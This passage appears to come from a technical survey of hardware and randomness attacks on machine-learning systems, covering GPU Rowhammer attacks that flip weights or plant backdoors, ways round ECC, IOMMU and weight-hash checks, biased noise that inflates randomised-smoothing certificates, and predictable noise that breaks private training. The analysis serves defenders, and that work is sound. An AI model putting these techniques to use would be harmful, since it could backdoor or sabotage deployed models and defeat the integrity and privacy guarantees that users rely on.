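Computers can block this last step with an IOMMU, a unit that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach. GDDRHammer and GeForge work only when the IOMMU is off (Schneier on Security, *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, 2026). The third attack, *GPUBreach* (2026), took control of the whole computer with the IOMMU on.

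An attacker with write access to the GPU's memory no longer depends on where the weak cells are, and could in principle replace as many weights as a backdoor needs. The attacker can also sabotage a model without changing its weights. In a statement quoted in Security Affairs' *GPUBreach exploit uses GPU memory bit-flips to achieve full system takeover*, the researchers describe altering a single branch instruction in Nvidia's matrix-multiplication library while it was in GPU memory. Accuracy fell from 80 per cent to zero, and checking the weights would not have revealed the change.

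These attacks had to make do with few flips. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, published a much stronger one in August and compared the rates:

| Attack | Card | Flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge (2026) | RTX A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach (2026) | RTX A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | RTX A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
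| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |
| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A4500 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A4000 | 72,768 |

Earlier attackers opened the decoy rows as often as the row that did the damage. GPUThor opens the damaging row much more often than the decoys and still gets past target row refresh. Lin and colleagues say that it produces up to 500 times as many flips as GDDRHammer, but that figure compares two different cards. On the A6000, the only card in the table that both attacked, it produces about 150 times as many. Finding a usable flip and taking over the A6000 took about 22 hours with GPUHammer's method and just over a minute with GPUThor's.

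The four cards in the table use GDDR6 memory. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers behind the earlier 2026 attacks tested 25 GPUs with GDDR6 and found most of them vulnerable, but could not compromise cards with the newer GDDR6X or GDDR7. GPUThor also failed to flip bits on several other GPUs, including the A10, L4, L40 and A30. Lin and colleagues don't know whether these cards resist Rowhammer or whether a better attack would work. The A30 uses high-bandwidth memory, as do the A100 and H100, which run many large models. This type of memory isn't inherently immune, since researchers with special test equipment have flipped bits in an older generation of it.

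### Error-correcting memory

When GPUHammer appeared, Nvidia advised customers to switch on error-correcting code (ECC), as The Hacker News (2025) reported. ECC stores check bits along with the data. Judging by the errors that Lin and colleagues provoked, these cards use 8 check bits for every 16 bytes. If one bit in such a group flips, the GPU finds and corrects it. It can detect two flips but not correct them. Three flips can look like a single flip of a different bit, in which case the GPU "corrects" that fourth bit, reports a successful repair and continues with the wrong data.

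ECC stopped all the GPU attacks before GPUThor, because they almost never produced two flips in one group. With ECC off, Lin and colleagues used GPUThor to hammer parts of the four cards, causing about 189,000 flips. There were two flips in 387 groups and three in 2 groups. They then switched ECC on and attacked the A6000 again, causing 94 errors that the card detected but could not correct, and one that it missed.

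A detected error stops every program on the card until someone resets it. GPUThor caused about one such error an hour, which Lin and colleagues estimate would put a cloud machine out of service for about five and a half hours a day. The card waits about 10 milliseconds before it stops the programs, which gives an attacker who has prepared the right page tables time to take control of the computer if the IOMMU is off. The error that the card missed allowed a takeover even with the IOMMU on. Finding suitable bits took about four days, and the final step took less than two minutes.

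Lin and colleagues showed that GPUThor can break error correction (ECC), but they demonstrated this on only one card, the A6000. They rented the other three cards they tested from a cloud provider that didn't let them switch on ECC. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* wrongly says that the attack broke ECC on all four. ECC takes up 6.25 per cent of the memory and can slow the card by up to 10 per cent, which may explain why some providers leave it off.

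ECC cannot protect the weights once an attacker controls the page tables. The attacker then changes the weights with ordinary writes, and the memory stores check bits that match the new values.

Nvidia now recommends combining several measures: ECC, a working IOMMU, a review of who shares each GPU, and monitoring for memory errors and unexpected resets. OSG (2026), a network that pools computers for researchers, lists them in a notice to its members. Nvidia says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route from the GPU to the rest of the computer, but the takeover through the undetected error is evidence against relying on this protection. An IOMMU also doesn't protect the model's weights, because it guards main memory and the weights are on the GPU.

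Monitoring should catch a clumsy attack, because GPUThor causes many correctable errors before one the attacker can use. But the card's error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and an error wrongly treated as correctable looks like a successful repair. Better row refresh would address the cause. Lin and colleagues recommend memory that counts how often programs open each row, which leaves no short list for decoys to fill, but owners can't add this to a card they already have.

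### Checking the weights after loading

Before loading a model, many systems check its file by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes. A match shows that the file was intact when the software read it. The software then copies the weights into memory, where they may stay for weeks. Rowhammer changes only this copy, so the file on disk still matches its hash. Restarting the program loads clean weights from the file, which removes both the backdoor and the evidence of it.

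A better check computes the hash of the weights in memory at regular intervals. This would catch ROBBIN's flips, because they stay in place until the program reloads the weights. The harm an attacker can do before detection depends on the interval. A service that answers 2,000 requests a second and checks its weights every ten minutes could give up to 1.2 million answers from an altered network before the check detected the change.

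The check also has to cover more than the weights, since GPUBreach altered the code that multiplies them. An attacker who controls the page tables might direct the checking program to a clean copy while the network runs on an altered one. The check is more trustworthy if it runs on hardware outside the attacker's control, but it must still get the data from the GPU. The check also cannot detect a pulse that disturbs one calculation and leaves the memory unchanged.

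### A proof that allows for flipped bits

Instead of trying to keep every bit intact, a verifier can prove that certain flips would do no harm. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, present BFAVerifier, which they describe as the first verifier of this kind. It handles networks whose weights and biases are small whole numbers. The property it tries to prove is that

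for every x in the stated region, and every θ′ that the attacker can produce from θ, the predicted class of f(x; θ′) is g.

Here g is the correct class. If the attacker can't change anything, θ′ always equals θ and this is an ordinary robustness certificate. By default, BFAVerifier assumes that the attacker can flip up to a chosen number of bits in any one of the network's weights or biases.

Checking every altered network separately takes too long. A network with 10,000 weights of 8 bits each has 80,000 possible single flips, and 1.62 million possible attacks if the attacker can flip up to four bits in one weight. BFAVerifier instead replaces a weight with the range of values that flips could give it. For example, a weight of 5 with one flipped bit would fall between −123 and 69. The verifier then calculates limits on the network's scores that hold across this range, so one calculation covers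 every possible flip in that weight. It can split a wide range into smaller ones to get tighter limits. If the limits are still too loose to be conclusive, it uses a slower, exact method.

Zhang and colleagues tested networks with 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons, some for reading digits and some for avoiding aircraft collisions, and allowed up to four flipped bits. They proved that most of the networks were safe from such attacks. The small classifier in the table would fail this test, because flipping the top bit of its first weight changes the class of (3, 2). A larger network can pass if no single number has that much influence.

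The assumption of one altered weight came from the attacks known at the time, which could typically manage only a single flip. It looks weaker now that GPUThor has flipped an average of 0.15 to 0.76 bits per memory row. A row holds one or two thousand 8-bit weights, so a network of ordinary size could contain many flips. ROBBIN also uses all the flips it gets. The verifier could in principle allow for two altered weights, but in a network with 10,000 weights that means about 3.2 billion possible attacks, even with only one flip per altered weight.

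BFAVerifier also assumes that biases have as few bits as weights, which had 4 to 8 in the experiments. Abumandour and colleagues did the most damage by attacking biases, which real systems keep in 32 bits. Zhang and colleagues also explicitly exclude attackers who can write to memory directly, as GPUBreach does. Their proofs therefore protect well against a stray flip or an attacker with one weak memory cell, but not against someone who has taken over the GPU.

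### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Researchers carried out all of these attacks, and only against their own programs. Three of the cards in the GPUThor experiments were ordinary rented cards, so vulnerable memory is already in commercial use. In its notice, OSG asks administrators to check their GPUs but mentions no victims, and there is no well-documented case of anyone using Rowhammer against a deployed neural network. This is only modestly reassuring, because a restart can erase the evidence. According to The Next Web, the researchers planned to release GPUThor's code on 15 November 2026, which may make the attack easier to copy.

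None of these researchers attacked a certified model. The attacks would probably work on one, because certified networks keep their weights in the same kinds of memory and number formats as other networks. Robustness to small changes in the input doesn't imply robustness to changes in the weights, and a weight that has grown by a factor of 2^128 will overwhelm almost any network. Randomised smoothing doesn't cancel the error either, because every noisy copy of the input passes through the same altered weights.

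Differential privacy is less exposed. Its guarantee still holds after any change to the finished weights, including flipped bits, as long as the change is made without going back to the training data. Flips during training are more dangerous, particularly in the random numbers that provide the noise.

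## Corrupted randomness in robustness certificates

Robustness certificates from randomised smoothing depend on random noise, so anyone who controls the noise can change the certificate without altering the network's weights or the arithmetic that uses them.

### How the certificate is calculated

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the formula now in common use. To make a noisy copy of an image, the certifier adds a separate random number to each value in the image. These numbers come from a normal (Gaussian) distribution, the bell-shaped curve, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, whose answer is the class that the original network is most likely to give to a noisy copy. The certifier then:

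1. runs the network on a few noisy copies, typically 100, and takes the most common answer as the candidate class;
2. runs it on many more fresh copies, often 100,000, and counts how many get that class;
3. uses the count to calculate p, a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets that class, with at most a 0.1 per cent chance that the bound is too high;
4. states a certified radius if p is above 1/2, and otherwise gives no answer.

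The general formula for the radius is

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

where q is an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up class. Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than z standard deviations above the mean, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this, turning a share into a number of standard deviations. All the other classes together have a probability of at most 1 − p, so the certifier can set q to 1 − p. The formula then simplifies to

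R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Altering the input by d shifts every noisy copy by d. Cohen and colleagues show that the classifier most vulnerable to this shift has a flat boundary perpendicular to d. For that classifier, the probability of the top class falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖d‖/σ), which stays above 1/2 as long as ‖d‖ is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p). The proof works for any network but assumes that the noise is Gaussian.

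Suppose σ is 0.25 and the certifier uses 10,000 copies. If the network assigns the top class to about 9,090 of them, p is 0.90, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and the radius is about 0.32. If it assigns the top class to about 9,930, p is 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and the radius is about 0.58. Biased noise that raises the count from 9,090 to 9,930 inflates the certified radius by a factor of 1.8, even though the network and the image are unchanged.

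The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, p is only about 0.9993, so the radius can't exceed 0.80.

### Why biased noise misleads the certifier

The earlier classifier with weights (3, 4) and bias −5 has a true radius of 2.4 at the input (3, 2). Smoothing gives the same radius when the noise is uncorrupted. With σ = 2, about 88.5 per cent of noisy copies fall in class A, so the radius is 2 × Φ⁻¹(0.885) = 2.4.

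Now suppose someone alters the random number generator so that it never returns a negative number. Positive noise can only raise the score, so every copy of (3, 2) lands in class A. With 10,000 copies, the certifier computes a radius of about 6.4. That radius covers (1.2, −0.4), the class B input from the earlier example, so the certificate is false. The noise never moved the input towards the boundary, so the certifier could not measure how close the boundary was.

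The same positive noise pushes inputs in class B towards class A. The input (0, 0) has a score of −5 and belongs to B, but only about 15 per cent of its noisy copies stay there, so the smoothed classifier gives the wrong class. An attacker who biases the noise will therefore inflate some certificates, shrink others and change some answers.

### The attack on a certified image classifier

In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) tested this idea on a system with a certificate. They used Cohen and colleagues' network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and certified 500 test images with σ = 0.25. For each image, they used 100 noisy copies to choose the class and 10,000 to calculate the radius.

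In a preliminary test, they replaced the Gaussian noise with noise from other distributions. Uniform noise, in which every value within a range is equally likely, inflated the radius by a factor of at least 1.5 for 35 per cent of the images they compared. It also made the classifier much less accurate. Of the 374 images classified correctly with Gaussian noise, only 128 were still classified correctly with uniform noise.

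Dahiya and colleagues then altered the generator itself. NumPy, a widely used numerical library, produces 64 random bits at a time and converts them into a normally distributed number. Some bits set the number's sign and the others set its size. The researchers changed selected bits before the conversion, which distorted the noise in one of three ways: too many positive values (skewness), too many values near zero, or too few values near zero. They tried four strengths of each distortion. The table gives results for the strongest and weakest, counting only images classified the same with and without the attack.

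| Distortion | Strength | Images with a radius inflated at least 1.5 times | Largest inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many positive values | Strongest | 28% | 81 times |
| Too many positive values | Weakest | 9% | 18 times |
| Too many values near zero | Strongest | 26% | 41 times |
| Too many values near zero | Weakest | 7% | 6 times |
| Too few values near zero | Strongest | 4% | 2.1 times |
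| Too few values near zero | Weakest | Less than 1% | 1.95 times |

The factor of 81 in Dahiya and colleagues' abstract comes from a single image. No radius in this experiment could exceed 0.80, so that image's radius with uncorrupted noise must have been below 0.01, which means the network was barely more likely than not to give the top class. The effect was far smaller for most images, and the strongest skew reduced the radius for 24 per cent of images.

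That version also reduced accuracy, with the number of correct answers falling from 374 to 314. Dahiya and colleagues write that a naive defender would not detect any of the altered generators, but a user who knew the accuracy with an unaltered generator would probably notice a drop of 12 percentage points. The weakest versions are more worrying because they reduced accuracy less. Of the 374 correct answers, 363 remained under the weakest skew and 369 under the weakest excess of values near zero.

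An inflated radius is unproven but may still be correct, because a network may resist larger changes than its uncorrupted certificate covers. Dahiya and colleagues did not search for harmful images inside the inflated radii. They rely on an experiment with a different network, in which Cohen and colleagues found harmful images for 17 per cent of inputs within 1.5 times the certified radius and for 53 per cent within twice that radius. The attack therefore produces unjustified certificates, many of which are probably false.

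An attacker might also want smaller radii. Dahiya and colleagues imagine an analyst who uses certified predictions to find enemy tanks in satellite images. An inflated radius could make the analyst trust a wrong identification, while a reduced one could make the system give no answer or waste time processing additional noisy copies.

### Which tests caught it

The standard tool for checking random bits has long been a set of 15 statistical tests in NIST's Special Publication 800-22. The frequency test, for example, checks whether a stream contains about as many ones as zeros. Even a good generator will sometimes fail a test by chance, so Dahiya and colleagues ran each test on 1,000 streams and required at least 980 passes, as NIST recommends.

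On streams of a million bits, three tests caught every version of the attack. The table shows how many of the 1,000 streams passed them.

| Test | Unaltered generator | Weakest excess of positive values | Weakest excess of values near zero | Weakest shortage of values near zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 991 | 299 | 309 | 0 |
| Cumulative sums | 992 | 322 | 323 | 0 |
| Runs | 990 | 805 | 233 | 0 |

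NIST's guidance allows these three tests on streams as short as 100 bits. On short streams, the tests missed the two versions of the attack that were hardest to detect, the weakest excess of positive values and the weakest excess of values near zero. Pass rates for these two versions fell clearly only above 100,000 bits. Dahiya and colleagues' claim that NIST's tests fail to detect the attack therefore holds only for short streams.

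The frequency test is much more likely to detect the weakest skew in a long stream of bits than in a short one. This skew makes one in five negative numbers positive. Half of the numbers would otherwise be negative, and the sign takes up one bit in 64, so the attack changes about one bit in 640 from 1 to 0. In a million bits, that removes about 1,560 of the expected 500,000 ones. The number of ones in an unaltered stream of that length has a standard deviation of 500, so the shift is about three standard deviations, and the stream should fail the test about 70 per cent of the time, as it did. In 100 bits, the attack removes an average of 0.16 ones, while chance alone moves the count by about 5.

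A defender has plenty of data for a longer test. Each CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 values, so 10,000 noisy copies use about 31 million random numbers, or about 2 billion bits. The noise for one certificate is about 2,000 times as long as a stream on which the three tests work.

Testing the raw bits does not show whether the finished noise is Gaussian. Dahiya and colleagues therefore also used the Shapiro–Wilk test, which measures how closely a sample follows a normal distribution. With 5,000 samples, the test caught every version they tried except the weakest excess of values near zero. That version had a p-value of 0.045, above the threshold of 0.01, so it passed. (A p-value is the probability that sound noise would look at least this abnormal by chance.)

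The test caught this version too once Dahiya and colleagues repeated it 1,000 times on samples of just 100. With 100,000 samples, all six normality tests they tried caught every altered generator, but one, the Lilliefors test, also rejected the unaltered generator. The shortage of values near zero was the easiest distortion to find in the raw bits but the hardest after conversion, so a defender needs to test both the raw bits and the converted values.

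Large sets of tests tend to produce false alarms. In *Statistical Quality and Reproducibility of Pseudorandom Number Generators in Machine Learning technologies*, Antunes (2025) applied a demanding set called BigCrush to 896 streams from each of several generators. About 30 per cent of the streams from two respected designs, PCG and Philox, failed at least one test. But Antunes calculates that even a perfect generator would produce a suspicious result about 27 per cent of the time, because there are so many tests. Using a much stricter threshold, he found no failures in NumPy's versions of either design. One failed test is therefore weak evidence of tampering, but the evidence becomes strong if the same test fails repeatedly.

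In their earlier experiment, Dahiya and colleagues also report that the Mersenne Twister, another common generator, failed nearly all of NIST's tests on every stream. Antunes's results cast doubt on this, since the generator consistently failed only one or two of the tests in BigCrush. Dahiya and colleagues may have recorded its output incorrectly, for instance by padding 32-bit numbers with zeros to make 64 bits. Such a mistake wouldn't affect their comparison between the altered and unaltered versions of NumPy's generator.

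### Could hardware do the same?

Dahiya and colleagues changed a few lines of software and did not attack any hardware. They argue that an attacker could get the same effect by flipping bits as random numbers travel between a processor and an accelerator, by disturbing the voltage of an FPGA that several customers share, or by using Rowhammer on stored numbers. Nobody has demonstrated any of these hardware attacks against randomised smoothing.

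Corrupting the numbers one at a time would be difficult. Even the weakest skew changes the sign of one number in ten, or about 3 million numbers for one CIFAR-10 certificate, and each number exists only briefly. Changing the generator's instructions once, while they are in memory, would be more practical, as GPUBreach did with those in Nvidia's matrix-multiplication library. If the accelerator generates the noise itself, a hardware trojan could also distort it there.

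A user could generate the noise on a trusted computer and send only noisy images to a cloud service. Dahiya and colleagues suggest that a dishonest service could still remove that noise with a denoising model and add its own, but they did not test this.

The usual precedent for this kind of sabotage is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator for cryptography. Whoever chose its constants could keep a secret that let them predict future outputs from earlier ones. According to Dahiya and colleagues, the US National Security Agency (NSA) pushed to include it in an official standard. Researchers raised concerns by 2005, but the security company RSA still made it the default in its BSAFE software library. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 revealed a covert NSA programme to weaken encryption standards. In April 2014, NIST proposed removing Dual_EC_DRBG from its recommendations, according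 to its *Random Bit Generation RBG*.

The Dual_EC_DRBG case shows that a powerful organisation can get a flawed random number generator into widely used products. It is a weaker precedent for how the attack on smoothing works, because Dual_EC_DRBG made numbers predictable to someone who knew the secret, while the attack on smoothing makes them follow the wrong distribution.

Predictability alone does much less damage to a smoothing certificate. A software generator calculates its whole sequence from a starting number called the seed. An attacker who could choose the seed but not change the generator would raise the radius in the first example only from 0.32 to about 0.34 by picking the most favourable of a million seeds. An attacker who also chose the image might do better by fitting it to the known noise. But in private training, predictable noise can destroy the guarantee.

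Numbers from a physical source can also be predictable and still pass statistical tests, according to guidance from the European standards body ETSI. For generators that measure a quantum process, ETSI advises evaluators to study how the device works, including the parts around the quantum source, and operators to monitor it while it runs (Help Net Security, *Quantum random numbers can pass the tests and still leak clues*, 2026). Most smoothing software uses a hardware source only for the seed, if at all, so a reliable one would not prevent the changes that Dahiya and colleagues made later in the process.

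### Proposals for better tests

Dahiya and colleagues want standards written specifically for machine learning. Cryptographers mainly need numbers that nobody can predict, whereas a smoothing certificate needs numbers with the right distribution. They propose that:

- official tests should cover the distributions that programs actually use, such as Gaussian noise, as well as the raw bits;
- a standard should combine several normality tests and specify a suitable sample size, for example 100,000;
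- evaluators should study a generator's design and code for backdoors, because a bad generator can pass statistical tests;
- designers of critical systems should treat the code that shapes random numbers as part of the trusted computing base.

They doubt that a system could test its random numbers continuously, because NIST's full set of tests takes hours to run. They therefore suggest separate tests for approving a system and for detecting attacks while it runs. The frequency test only has to count ones, so it should need much less computation.

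*One RNG to Rule Them All* found that few machine-learning libraries do even basic checks of this kind. Most test whether the same seed gives the same numbers, but an altered generator can easily pass that test. Of the 13 libraries surveyed, only JAX Privacy and TensorFlow statistically tested any of the distributions their users rely on, and TensorFlow tested only some of them. According to the survey, NumPy's generators are not cryptographically secure, although Dahiya and colleagues describe the one they attacked as NIST-certified for cryptographic use.

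The same paper introduces RNGGuard, a tool that finds calls to random functions in a library's source code and replaces insecure ones while the program runs, which slows the program moderately. RNGGuard can instead test the numbers as the program produces them, but this is considerably slower unless it tests only some of them or runs the tests in the background. Checking only the final result may not be enough in other applications either. *Blind PRNG Hijacking* (You, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that biased a language model's choice of words through its random number generator. Neither the text's hidden watermark nor six statistical tests revealed the tampering.

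For a smoothing certificate, the owner can also repeat the calculation on another machine with an independent generator. Two uncorrupted runs of the first example would usually give radii within about 0.01 of each other, so a false radius of 0.58 would be easy to tell from the true one of 0.32. This check is slow, however, as Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds on one GPU to certify one image from ImageNet, a large photograph collection.

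NIST decided to revise its tests before Dahiya and colleagues published their attack. NIST (2022) said that the new version would reject the use of the tests for assessing cryptographic generators, and its list of planned changes does not mention machine learning. NIST had not begun a draft by February 2025, and its list of announcements, last updated in December 2025, does not include one. The version available from NIST dates from 2010, with small software corrections from 2014. *Testing the tests* (2025) found imprecise constants, wrong worked examples and software bugs in it. NIST plans to consider supporting shorter sequences, but the attack on smoothing is easier to detect in longer ones.

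## Missing or predictable noise in private training

Private training needs the right amount of noise and, unlike a smoothing certificate, also needs that noise to stay secret. If a chip adds too little noise, or noise that an attacker can work out, the trained model still works normally, but the privacy guarantee for the people in its training data no longer holds.

### How private training works

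Ordinary training repeats one step many thousands of times. Software picks a small batch of examples. For each example, it calculates the gradient of the error, which is a list with one number per weight. It then averages the gradients and uses the average to adjust the weights. An unusual example can change the weights noticeably, so someone may be able to tell from the finished model that the example was in the training data.

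Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) limits that pull and hides what remains of it. In the version that McMahan, Andrew and colleagues (2018) describe in *A General Approach to Adding Differential Privacy to Iterative Training Procedures*, the software does the following at each step:

1. It chooses each of the n examples with a small probability q.
2. It clips each chosen example's gradient g by multiplying it by min(1, S/‖g‖), so that no gradient is longer than S.
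3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the total.
4. It divides by qn, the expected number of examples, and updates the weights.

If S is 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). The gradient (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5 and doesn't change. Adding or removing one example can then change the total by at most 1, so the noise has to hide a change of that size.

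Each training step reveals a little about the data, so a program called a privacy accountant adds up the privacy loss over the whole run and reports the final ε and δ. It calculates them from settings such as σ and q, without measuring the noise the machine actually added.

An accelerator usually calculates and clips the gradients, and it may also generate the noise. PyTorch, for example, uses one random number generator on the CPU and another on the GPU, according to *One RNG to Rule Them All*. A faulty or malicious chip could therefore pick predictable batches, fail to clip the gradients, or weaken the noise.

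### How much noise the guarantee needs

For a single noisy result, the classical formula is

σ = Δ × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε, for ε below 1.

Δ is the sensitivity, the most that one person's data can change the result before the noise goes in. It is 1 in the example above. If δ is 10⁻⁵ and ε is 0.4, then ln(125,000) is about 11.74, the square root of twice that is about 4.845, and σ is 4.845/0.4, or about 12.1.

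Now suppose the chip halves every noise value. The standard deviation falls to 6.06, and the formula supports an ε of only 4.845/6.06 = 0.8. Leaving δ aside, one person's data can now make a result up to 2.2 times as likely, instead of 1.5 times. The accountant still reports 0.4, because the setting for σ is still 12.1. Poor clipping has the same effect:

| What the chip does | Actual σ | Actual Δ | ε that the formula supports | ε in the report |
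|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works correctly | 12.1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Halves the noise | 6.06 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Lets through gradients of length 2 | 12.1 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Adds no noise | 0 | 1 | No finite value | 0.4 |

Nobody has demonstrated such a chip, so these figures are only a calculation. Anyone who measured the spread of the noise could easily tell that it had been halved, since 5,000 values are enough to estimate a standard deviation to within about 1 per cent. But tests of the raw random bits would miss the change, and normality tests such as Shapiro–Wilk would miss it because halved Gaussian noise is still Gaussian. Testing the generator would also fail if the chip weakened the noise only when adding it to the gradients.

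Choosing batches at random also protects privacy. If each person's data has a 1% chance of being in a batch (q = 0.01), the privacy loss from one step falls to roughly a hundredth, because an attacker can't tell whether the step used a particular person's data. This reduction depends on keeping the batches secret, so McMahan and colleagues want a cryptographically secure generator for choosing the batches as well as for the noise.

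### Noise that an attacker can subtract

Suppose a hospital adds random noise to its count of patients with some illness before publishing it. The true count is 101 and the noise is −8.3, so the hospital publishes 92.7. An attacker who knows the random number generator's seed can calculate the noise, subtract it and get 101. If one of those patients were missing from the data, the attacker would get 100 instead.

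The probability of recovering 101 is therefore 1 with that patient's data and 0 without it. As with the survey coin that always lands tails, no finite ε allows that difference, and a δ of 0.00001 is far too small to cover it. Adding more noise doesn't help, because the attacker subtracts all of it.

The attack also works if the attacker sees only a finished neural network. Differential privacy is supposed to protect a person even from an attacker who knows everybody else's data. If the attacker also knows the seeds for the starting weights, the batches and the noise, nothing about the training is random to them. They can train the network twice, with and without the person's example, and see which result matches the published model. Rounding differences could make the comparison less clear if they used a different type of GPU from the one used in the original training.

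The owner can't discover the problem by testing the noise. A cryptographically secure generator stretches a short seed into a long sequence that no efficient test can tell from true randomness, unless the tester has the seed. An attacker who has it can compute every digit of the noise. Auditing tools for differential privacy run a program on two datasets that differ in one record and compare the results, and *One RNG to Rule Them All* reports that they miss insecure generators too. The results have the right distribution, and the tools can't detect whether anyone can predict them.

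Strictly speaking, no software generator satisfies the definition of differential privacy, which sets no limit on the attacker's computing power. Someone with unlimited time could try all 2^128 values of a 128-bit seed. McMahan and colleagues point out that practically all implementations therefore provide a weaker property, computational differential privacy, which holds against attackers with realistic computing power. This is a technicality as long as the seed is secret and hard to guess.

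Some seeds are easy to guess. *One RNG to Rule Them All* gives the example of TensorFlow Federated, a library for federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without handing over their data. The library takes the seed for its noise from the server's clock. A participant who knows when the server started to within ten seconds has only 10 million possible seeds to try, one for each microsecond, equivalent to guessing a 23-bit seed. They can search for the right one on their own computer, then reconstruct the noise in every round and remove it.

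Other libraries are vulnerable in less obvious ways. Opacus, a library for private training in PyTorch, offers a secure random number generator but leaves it off by default because it is slow. The add-on that supplies it hasn't been updated since 2021 and doesn't work with current versions. McMahan and colleagues presented their method together with the TensorFlow Privacy library, but *One RNG to Rule Them All* found that the library doesn't offer the kind of generator they said was needed. An attacker could exploit these software flaws without tampering with hardware.

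### Distrust of hardware generators

A chip maker could build in the same weakness on purpose. Many Intel processors contain a random number generator that measures electrical noise in a small circuit and scrambles the measurements with a cipher. The generator tests its own output and shuts down if the statistics look wrong. A malicious version could ignore the noise and encrypt the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a key known to its designer, and its output would still pass the tests.

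Garfinkel and Leclerc (2020) recount in *Randomness Concerns When Deploying Differential Privacy* that the US Census Bureau had to consider this possibility when it planned the 2020 census. The Bureau expected to need about 90 terabytes of random data and at first intended to use only Intel's generator. Its outside reviewers worried about a single point of failure. They cited ANSI X9.31, an older standard for random number generators that requires a secret key. Researchers had found twelve certified products whose own documentation described a fixed key written into the source code.

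In 2012 an independent review called the design of Intel's generator robust. The next year, a petition asked the developers of Linux to stop using it because it might contain a backdoor, which nobody could easily check for in the silicon. Garfinkel and Leclerc report this suspicion and the precedent of Dual_EC_DRBG, but no evidence that Intel's generator has a backdoor.

The Bureau decided to seed a software generator with a mixture of Intel's random numbers and the operating system's, so an attacker who can predict only Intel's numbers still doesn't know the seed. But the mixing happens on the same processor, so it doesn't protect against a processor that is malicious throughout.

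### Rounding errors that reveal the answer

Even secret noise of the right size can fail if the machine can't produce every value. Suppose a crude generator can only return 0, ±0.3, ±0.7 or ±1.2, and an attacker knows that the true answer is either 10 or 11. If the published result is 10.7, the attacker can't be sure which it is, because both 10 + 0.7 and 11 − 0.3 are possible. If the result is 11.2, the true answer must be 10, because the generator can't return 0.2.

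Floating-point noise has gaps like these, only much smaller. In 2012 Ilya Mironov showed that an attacker could use them to defeat Laplace noise, the most common form of private noise at the time. Holohan and Braghin (2021) explain in *Secure Random Sampling in Differential Privacy* that a typical program converts one of 2^53 evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1 into noise. The attacker takes each candidate for the true answer, subtracts it from the published result and checks whether any starting number could have produced the difference. Under some conditions, Mironov could reconstruct an entire database with certainty.

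DP-SGD uses Gaussian noise, which many libraries generate from two random numbers instead of one. Jin, McMurtry and colleagues (2021) adapted the attack to this noise in *Are We There Yet?*. They used Opacus to train a network with 26,010 weights to read digits, in batches of 64 images. The attacker was the server in federated learning, which sees a noisy gradient and has to decide which of two batches, differing in one image, it came from. The server checked every number in the gradient against both batches and chose the batch that could have produced more of them.

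In a deliberately easy case, where the other images all showed the same digit and the extra one showed a zero, the server was right up to 92.56 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the server did no better than that with an ordinary mixed batch. But differential privacy is supposed to cover the easy case too. At the highest noise level in the experiment, a standard deviation of 250, ideal Gaussian noise would have limited the server's accuracy to about 50.2 per cent.

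More noise made the attack stronger, because large floating-point numbers are further apart than small ones. A user who chose a smaller ε for safety, and so added more noise, was easier to attack. In a simpler test on a noisy count, Jin and colleagues attacked a sampler from the Go programming language. The attack reached a conclusion at least 76 per cent of the time, and at least 99 per cent of those conclusions were correct.

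All this happened on ordinary processors that worked as designed. A malicious chip could widen the gaps by using fewer random bits, although nobody has tried this.

### Discrete noise and the time it takes

Mironov's own fix, the snapping mechanism, rounds the published result to a coarse grid. If ε is 1/32, it can publish only multiples of 32. Holohan and Braghin propose combining several noise values into one, so that the attacker has too many combinations to check. If the noise comes from three starting numbers, the attacker needs around 2^106 checks. They warn that GPUs often calculate with fewer bits per number, which makes the search easier.

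Discrete noise is a more thorough repair. It takes only whole numbers, or whole multiples of a small step. The true answer is a multiple of the same step, so any published value could have come from any dataset. Jin and colleagues found that a network trained with discrete noise in steps of 0.001 was as accurate as one trained with ordinary Gaussian noise.

The time taken to generate discrete noise can reveal the noise's size. One common method in effect tosses a weighted coin until it lands heads and uses the number of tosses as the size of the noise, so larger noise takes longer to generate. Jin and colleagues timed two published implementations, one of them from Google, over millions of runs and found that the average time rose linearly with the size of the noise.

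They then used the timing to attack a noisy total of people's credit, where one person had either 5,000 or nothing. Success rose with ε, from 69.15 per cent at ε = 1 to a maximum of 99.65 per cent in tests up to ε = 10. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because an attacker without the timing could do as well by picking whichever of the two possible true totals was closer to the published one. That guess is wrong only when the noise moves the published total more than halfway towards the wrong one. For Laplace noise, this has a probability of ½e^(−ε/2), so the guess is right 69.7 per cent of the time at ε = 1 and 99.66 per cent at ε = 10. The straight-line relationship is better evidence that the timing leaks information.

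Neither figure is about private training. Jin and colleagues expect timing attacks to work less well against DP-SGD because the attacker would see only the total time taken to generate thousands of noise values.

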